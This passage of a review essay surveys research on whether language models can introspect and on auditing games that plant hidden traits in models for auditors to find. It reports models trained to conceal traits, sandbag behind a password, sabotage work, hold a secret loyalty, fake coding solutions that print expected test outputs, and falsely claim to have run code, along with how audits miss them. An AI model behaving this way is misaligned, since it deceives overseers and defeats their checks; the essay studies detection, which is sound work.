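Before training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained Meta's Llama 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict Llama's behaviour, using the same number of examples for each. On sets of questions that neither had trained on, Llama predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. When further training changed a model's answers, its predictions changed too. The models were bad at predicting properties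 of longer outputs, such as stories.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer as usual and then takes its second letter. If so, the model has a modest kind of privileged access, because GPT-4o would arrive at the animal it would name itself rather than the one Llama would name. But it could do this without any representation of itself, as long as it could answer the question and spell.

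The comparison also has a confound, because Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, addressed this by testing 21 open models, some of them near-twins that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. For each pair of sentences, S₁ and S₂, they first measured the model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigned to them:

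log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The model was then asked which sentence was better English. If a model's answers are based on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model.

Song and colleagues found that a model's answers were somewhat better at predicting the probabilities of models similar to it, but being the same model added nothing once they took similarity into account. Even within one model, the correlation between the answers and the probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, about which word should come next, gave the same result. These results are strong evidence against privileged access to these probabilities in these models. However, the more similar two models are, the less there is for either to know about itself that isn't also true of the other. Unlike Binder and colleagues, Song and colleagues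 didn't train the models for the task, and they didn't test the leading closed models.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports a positive result without training. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks. A model has to predict a particular word in its answer, predict what it would decide in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length, identify which of five versions of a question led to one of its answers, or write clues that let a fresh copy of itself guess a secret word. On average, models did better on tasks about themselves than other models did on the same tasks. The p-value was 0.021, so if there were no real advantage, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time.

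This comparison doesn't control for similarity, which is a serious weakness because Naphade and colleagues chose tasks on which different models give very different answers. Two sisters may do well at a guessing game because the same clue makes both think of the same word, even if neither knows anything special about her own mind. A copy of a model is even more similar to it than one sister is to another. On the ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions of its eventual decisions were closer to those decisions than its immediate answers were, but asking a model to predict a considered decision might simply make it consider the dilemma more carefully.

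Sometimes a model has no private information about itself to draw on. *Temperature* is a setting that makes a model's choice of words more or less random, and an earlier study had reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up by Song and others. After writing a "crazy" sentence, the model generally said that its temperature was high, and after a "factual" one that it was low, whatever the setting really was. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence guessed just as well. Temperature affects how a program picks each word from probabilities that the network has already calculated, so the network can infer the setting only from the words, as Bem would have expected.

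### Predicting one's own tendencies

People who ask a model about itself usually want to know how it tends to behave, not which letter it would write. Blandfort and Pawar studied such tendencies with nine sets of behavioural tests on nine models, running three of the models both with and without reasoning. In one set, the user disagreed after the model had answered an exam question correctly. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model gave in for each exam subject and correlated these rates with various predictions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the differences between subjects perfectly.

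| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its own prediction from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own prediction after seeing its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model's prediction from the same record | 0.28 |
| Its own prediction after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction for "capable AI agents in general" from the same questions | 0.28 |
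| The average of other models' predictions about themselves from the same questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information helped the models, but a model's predictions about itself were no better than its predictions about AI agents in general. Another model that had read its record predicted its behaviour better than the model itself did. The figure of 0.35 may exaggerate how well outsiders do, because it averages several models' answers and so contains less random error than a single answer. But Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour. The average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models', so there was hardly any sign of self-knowledge.

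This would mean little if all the models behaved alike. To check, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the measurable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to that model. If the average of the other models predicts it with a correlation of r, and measurement errors would limit even a perfect predictor to a correlation of c, the specific share is

1 − (r/c)²

With an r of 0.6 and a c of 0.8, for example, it is 44%. The estimates ranged from about 4%, for which exam subjects a model finds hard, to about 97%, for some tests of whether agents follow a company's policies. So on some of the tests, a model could have known a lot about itself. But on the tests of agents, the models saw only the start of each task, so their predictions may have been poor partly because a long interaction is hard to foresee.

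When models had only a description to go on, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The more advanced models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour.

Blandfort and Pawar's explanation also accounts for Binder's more positive result. A model can work out one answer and then describe it, but a single run of the network doesn't show how often the model gives in across hundreds of conversations. To know that, it would need a record of those conversations, which an outsider could also read.

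### Reporting a rule learned in training

Plunkett and colleagues found a way in 2025 to give models tendencies that common sense couldn't predict. They trained a model to choose on behalf of fictional characters, each with randomly generated preferences. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated this with 100 characters. One of them is Gregor Samsa, who chooses washing machines by five attributes, including noise and price. The value of a machine is

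U = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + p₅a₅

where each a is an attribute, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each p is the weight that Samsa gives it. Suppose that the weights are −60 for noise and −20 for price, and that two machines differ only in these. A quiet, expensive machine with values of 0.2 and 0.9 scores −30, and a loud, cheap one with 0.7 and 0.1 scores −44, so Samsa prefers the quiet one. The training examples contained only the choices and never mentioned the weights. In a separate conversation, Atkinson and colleagues then asked the model to state the weights.

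After 1,000 training steps, the choices of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but the preference weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with the ones it was using. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report weights. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well without learning to report accurately.

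The model's input contained no record of its choices, so its reports must have come from what it had stored during training. It is less clear that this counts as privileged access. An outsider with the training examples could calculate the weights from them, much as Atkinson and colleagues did from the model's choices. The model may also have learned facts about Samsa rather than about itself.

Atkinson and colleagues then tested whether the models' choices and reports used the same stored preferences. They trained 32 pairs of models on new characters. One model in each pair started from the early version of Qwen and reported inaccurately, while the other started from the late version and reported accurately. For each model, they measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and to the reports. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average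 similarity was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This suggests that the accurate reports depend at least partly on what drives the choices.

### Noticing a change in one's own activations

Some experiments ask models about their activations instead of their behaviour. In one design, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model some sentences with their group labels, and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that this task doesn't require access to the activations, since simple classifiers that saw only the words did as well as the models or better. When they defined the groups in a way unrelated to the sentences' meaning, a model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group.

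*Concept injection* avoids this problem because the experimenter changes the activations but not the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded Claude's activations in response to "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern of activity for each concept. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added one of the patterns to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

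With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection by reading its own answer. Injections also didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

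In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into a conversation as if the model had said it. When he asked about the word, the model usually called it an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from just before the word, the model tended to say it had used the word on purpose. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have used its earlier activations to judge what it had intended.

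It is doubtful whether a model that detects an injection also recognises what the injected thought was about. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its intelligible answers but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the model partly recognised the injected concept, we would expect more of its wrong guesses to be related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people notice that something has happened and then make up the details.

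At many layers, Qwen was also about as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it reported injections in itself more often than in another model, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials with a strong injection. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made this false claim, so it did detect some injections, but fewer than it reported.

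Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the models could answer that somebody had manipulated the prompt, they couldn't reliably distinguish this from an injected thought. They seem to have detected something unusual without identifying whether it came from the prompt or from an injection.

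In more recent experiments, the model has to say where the change was, so it can't succeed just by saying yes. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence it was. The fully pretrained version of OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time when the change was in the first layer, but only 37.7% when it was in the seventh. Guessing would give 11.1%.

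Rubin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to find the sentence from the activations at the point where the model answers. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was still guessing. Even when the model's weights were still random, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time. The change is evidently easy to detect in the activations, so a model that learns to detect it may have no broader knowledge of its own workings.

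In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters whether their computation had changed. Their answers scored 0.5007 at separating altered runs from unaltered ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But in two of the models, classifiers could detect the change from the activations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so the activations contained information that the models didn't report. A model that Ferrara trained to report such changes got all 200 test trials right.

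These results are compatible, because success depends heavily on the set-up. Rubin's model did much worse when the change was made a few layers later. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked three models which of ten positions contained an injection, and average accuracy ranged from 44% to 66%. But they had first chosen the best layer and strength for each model and kept the 300 concepts that it located most accurately. Barez and colleagues conclude from the research so far that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. That conclusion seems right for injected changes, where the text contains no clue to the change.

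### Whether a report depends on the state it describes

A model might report an internal state accurately by relying on something else that varies with it. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) attributes this concern to Morris and Plunkett. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, tested it by training small models to report how active one of their own neurons was at a particular word. After ordinary training, the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value during the run, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in later layers, because the models had learned to predict the value without reading it.

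Including replaced values in the training fixed most of this and made the models' reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. However, the skill didn't extend to neurons or layers absent from training, so a model can learn to read particular parts of itself without gaining a general view.

Reports about feelings raise the same question. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments that injected a "pain" state into models. The state changed their behaviour, and a classifier could detect it at the point where the answer forms. Training could teach a model to name the state without error. Without that training, models reported it no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The lack of reports was therefore poor evidence that the state was absent. A report from a model with that training wouldn't show that it feels anything either,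 because the experimenters taught it which word to use.

The claim that models represent their own states has the least support. Lindsey says his experiments don't directly demonstrate such representations, but he argues that a model that answers yes when asked whether it is having an unexpected thought must in some way have registered that it is having one. Singh and colleagues reply that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold. Its reports would be accurate and use privileged access, but the rule wouldn't monitor the state as such.

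Zou and colleagues object that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection, as long as the report depends on the internal change and doesn't merely translate it into words. They also found that in all three models, one small group of components influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two components in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers made these later components attend to a different position, the model usually reported that position instead. This is good evidence that the reports depend on internal events, but a threshold rule connected to a pointer could work the same way. It would be more informative to know whether the first group responds differently to an injected thought than to a prompt that merely makes the model's state unusual.

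An observer with only black-box access can't tell whether a model monitors its own states or follows such a rule, because both could produce the same reports. The model can't tell by examining its own answers either.

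## How well AI auditors do from the outside

When an auditor reports that a model has no hidden faults, there is usually no way to check, because nobody knows which faults the auditor should have found. Researchers get around this with an *auditing game*, in which one team trains a model to have a particular trait and an auditor who doesn't know the trait has to find it. The first auditors were teams of people. Now the auditor is often another language model, which can play the same game many times without retaining the answer.

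### Planting a trait and hiding it

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for such games. Each is Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, trained to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 traits. Some traits, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular settings. One version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally. Another, when given an impossible programming problem, writes code that just prints the answers the tests expect and presents it as a complete solution.

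Traits were planted in half of the models by training them on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the trait, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the trait. After training, every model showed its trait more strongly than the original Llama did.

Many of the models then admitted to the trait when asked. In a post about the project, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on conversations confessed in about 9% of tests and models trained on documents in about 51%. A model trying to hide a trait wouldn't confess so readily, so a second round of training taught the models not to admit to theirs. An automated questioner extracted confessions, and a language model rewrote them to remove the admissions. The weaker form of this secrecy training only had models imitate the rewritten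 answers. The stronger form also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and the confession rate fell to about 1–2%. Combining 14 traits, two ways to plant them and two kinds of secrecy training produced 56 models.

### The investigator and its tools

The investigator was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late-2026 standards. It could give the target standing instructions, send it messages and continue a conversation, which is roughly what most commercial interfaces allow. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten traits that the target might have. Another language model compared the ten guesses with the target's true trait, and any match counted as a success.

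Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations of each target with each of 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 in all. One set was chat alone. Each of the others added one tool:

- Four black-box tools. The investigator could write the first words of the target's reply (*prefilling*), make the target write the user's next message (*user sampling*), have it continue a piece of raw text (*text completion*), or read transcripts from Petri, a program that runs test conversations automatically.
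- Three *scaffolded* versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion. A helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, following a hint from the investigator if there was one, and returned all the target's responses.
- Five white-box tools. Two of them *steered* the target by adding a pattern to its activations, to push it towards honesty or towards confession. The other three translated its activations into labelled features, likely next words or descriptions in plain English.

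Scaffolded tools did best:

| Tools | Investigations that found the trait |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

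The target's training mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with weaker secrecy training, but 22.2% of the time on conversation-trained models with stronger secrecy training. White-box tools raised the average success rate on document-trained models with weaker secrecy training from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with weaker secrecy training, and the investigator did slightly worse with them on both types of model when the secrecy training was stronger. On conversation-trained models with stronger secrecy training, the hardest group, the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone, and the best tool added only 2.1 percentage points.

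Scaffolded text completion succeeded largely because of how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the traits. It worked in 86.6% of investigations of the easiest group, probably because a model trained on thousands of articles about its own trait tends to write another when given text to complete. An ordinary model won't have been trained on such articles unless its developer has published some.

The scoring is also generous. A developer who received the ten guesses wouldn't know which, if any, was right. And since every target had a planted trait, the investigator never had to decide whether there was anything to find.

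### Having evidence and using it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator, by running them on fixed prompts and asking a language model whether the results pointed to the trait. Some tools that did well on this test were of little use to the investigator. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

The investigator often didn't use the tools it had. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often made the target begin with words the target would probably have chosen anyway. The scaffolded tools avoid this problem because the helper model does the work.

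Other tools distracted investigators from better ideas. Investigators that read Petri's summaries sent the target only about a third as many probes as those with chat alone, and half of them used those probes to test Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped with a model that agreed with users even when the users were wrong. Investigators with the summaries identified it in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they identified a model with a strong concern for animals in only 37, compared with 60 for chat alone. Honesty steering hurt the investigations more, because it made targets admit to faults they didn't have.

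Auditors can fail even with good evidence, because they still have to interpret it. For the model that faked its programming solutions, one tool listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Another target became peppier over the course of a conversation. Petri's summaries described exactly that, but the investigator attributed it to flattery. GPT-4o made similarly poor use of its later examples in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

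When a tool helped, it usually showed the investigator where to look. One target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific laws. In the easiest version of this target, the investigator found the trait in 1 of 16 investigations using chat alone. The list of features raised this to 8, the plain-English descriptions of activations to 14, and scaffolded prefilling to 15.

No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the investigator found the trait in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another. When made to write the user's side of a conversation, the target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then posed as one. An outsider might not have guessed this trigger, but the target's output revealed it.

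A poor result may also be due to the particular tool used. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better-built honesty steering tool that found 83–91% of the traits in the models trained on documents, compared with 35–39% for the original tool and 42–44% for an investigator without steering.

### Auditing games with people

In an earlier game, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of *reward models*, the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams then tried to find the hidden objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only query the model failed.

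This is limited evidence for white-box access, because only one team lacked it and the winners also had the training data. Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI investigator and found that both interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning, and an auditor can search training data without looking inside the model.

Anthropic's investigator solved the challenge in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Some of that increase would come from the extra attempts alone. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, have a 43% chance of at least one success, although somebody would still have to recognise it. Anthropic had also used this challenge while developing the investigator, so both figures may be too high.

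Another of Anthropic's agents received a description of a behaviour and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test could tell a model with the behaviour from one without it. A different agent held hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted traits, but left people with many transcripts to review.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a light version of the audit Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, without teaching them to hide it, and added two harmless models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. Using the auditor's reports and transcripts, a researcher correctly classified all five models within two hours. The auditor's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the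 three saboteurs. The auditor had nearly always flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they got lost among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a much harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team trained two models to *sandbag*, or hide their abilities during tests. Each did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The red team also made three harmless models with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers using transcripts, prompts and *probes*, which are simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. The blue team classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models.

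The transcripts contained little evidence of sandbagging because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate the outputs of a real, weaker model. An observer without the password saw roughly what an honest but less capable model would produce. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but they also flagged the double negatives.

In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The blue team found the sandbagger it had missed but got only two out of five right, fewer than random guessing would get on average.

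Outside audits have also done badly at finding traits that apply only in narrow circumstances. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report that standard prompting methods never exposed a planted loyalty when the auditor didn't know whom it favoured, and rarely did even when the auditor knew.

### When the target's reasoning mentions the trait

Some planted traits are much easier for the same auditor to find than others. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, looked for the reason in a set of models with biases about medical patients. One bias made a model more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, another made it recommend more aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third made it recommend lower doses for Asian patients. The models were trained only on which answer to choose, not on how to justify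 it, so when Wang and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, any explanation came from habits the original model already had.

They audited 163 models that showed their bias reliably. The auditor, Google's Gemma 4 31B, saw ten cases in which the bias could appear and then had 15 turns to question the model. A judge scored its description of the bias from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues also calculated each model's *verbalisation rate*:

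v = (biased answers whose reasoning explicitly uses the bias) / (all biased answers examined)

If a model gives 50 biased answers and cites the patient's race in 40 of them, v is 80%.

The correlation between the verbalisation rate and the success of black-box audits was 0.79, so the auditor did well mostly when the target stated its bias in its written reasoning. This is worrying for outside audits, because models in the experiments with hints often left out what influenced them. However, the correlation doesn't prove that the written reasoning helped the auditor. The auditor found the race bias most often and the age bias least often, and if the figure pools all three biases, it may partly reflect other differences between them.

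White-box tools didn't reliably help auditors when models didn't mention their biases. All three tools that Wang and colleagues tried improved the audits of models with the race bias, but steering models with the age bias towards honesty lowered the auditor's score by 0.21.

### Whether outside access is enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues argue that outside tests can miss failures, mislead auditors about their causes and give developers little help in fixing them. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a bad answer more likely, while an outsider has to guess. The auditor can also test a claim about causes directly, by changing an activation and seeing whether the behaviour changes, and can train the model further to bring out abilities that prompts don't reveal. *AI Integrity* (2026) agrees that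 black-box tests are unlikely to uncover even basic planted triggers, but adds that white-box methods face significant challenges too.

The usual defence of outside tests, given in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, is that they work on any kind of model and show the behaviour that users will meet. AuditBench supports this defence less than it seems to, even though its three best tools were all black-box. Prefilling, user sampling and text completion require more control over the prompt than most commercial interfaces offer. An ordinary outsider is closer to the investigator with chat alone, which failed almost two-thirds of the time. The comparison between inside and outside tools was also uneven, because the three tools that read activations covered 50 prompts fixed in advance, while the scaffolded tools could run 100 new prompts at a time on whatever the investigator suspected.

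The second half of the reply holds only for situations the auditor thought to try, and only if the model doesn't act differently when it recognises a test. With a user who works at Anthropic, PRISM-4 would behave in a way that most of its auditors never saw.

Casper and colleagues are right that black-box access is insufficient, at least for traits that a model rarely shows or has learned to conceal. White-box access may not be sufficient either, since trials so far give only modest support to tools that read or steer activations. Barez and colleagues favour studying internals, but they list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks. Black-box audits work fairly well for traits that a model shows openly and often, and they cost less.

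The more promising results come from methods that retrain the target. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to a model's weights that makes the model describe what it has learned. They developed it on nearly 600 models with known traits, all made from the same original, and then attached it to new models made from that original. On AuditBench, an investigator with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. The add-on's lead is uncertain, because these comparison figures differ from the current ones in *AuditBench*, where the best black-box tool reaches 58.0%. When Shenoy and colleagues tried the add-on on the UK institute's sandbaggers, the models described something like sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for comparable models that didn't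 sandbag. This difference is useful evidence, but too weak on its own to establish that a model is sandbagging.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use training as a test. The auditor writes blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and trains the model on them, but lets only a small random share p of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should need less change to start showing it openly. If e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour afterwards, the result is

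R = e(p) / e(100%)

If a model scores 6 out of 10 after a limited training run and 8 after a full one, R is 0.75. An R near zero would mean that the model learned almost nothing from the limited run.

Kane and colleagues first tested five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers, and the other never did. The researchers couldn't tell the two apart with ten prompting attacks, but they could by training 5% of the weights. As with the misprints in Levesque's addition books, the change revealed a difference that had not shown in the answers.

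An auditor using this method has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. But the tests can be done without reading the model's weights. Some companies let customers train a model through an interface, and Kane and colleagues suggest that such services could be adapted for these tests, which would let outsiders run them.

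### Traits that nobody planted

All of these success rates are for traits planted on purpose, usually through a short burst of training on a narrow topic. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A trait that develops over months of ordinary training may be more spread out than a planted one, which would make it harder to detect with white-box tools.

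In one experiment, Shenoy and colleagues tested two AuditBench traits. Models reported the trait in 22–26% of answers when the researchers added it after building their tool, but in only 8–10% when it was already present in the model they built the tool on. The second case is closer to the position of an auditor facing a finished product.

Planting a trait can also damage the model in ways that make it harder to audit. Wang and colleagues examined models that another group had trained to answer only yes or no. One of them gave no reasons even when asked to explain a decision, so an outside auditor would learn little from it, even though it had not been trained to be secretive. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method, a white-box tool's results tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a similar accident, Sheshadri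 and colleagues had an error in their data that led many of the models with stronger secrecy training to invent the user's next message, and they had to retrain those models and repeat their experiments.

Natural traits might be easier to find in one respect. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models had learned to underperform without having to reason about it. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might reason about this in writing, where an auditor could read it, but it might also adapt to whatever the auditor tried.

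Some direct evidence comes from traits that nobody planted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it had no way to. A large automated search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that make the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the weights in their add-on to the model, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours, which matches the search.

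Outside audits have found natural traits too. Anthropic's broad search agent found that Claude 4 models could drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. But nobody can calculate a success rate from such findings without knowing how many other traits the agent missed.
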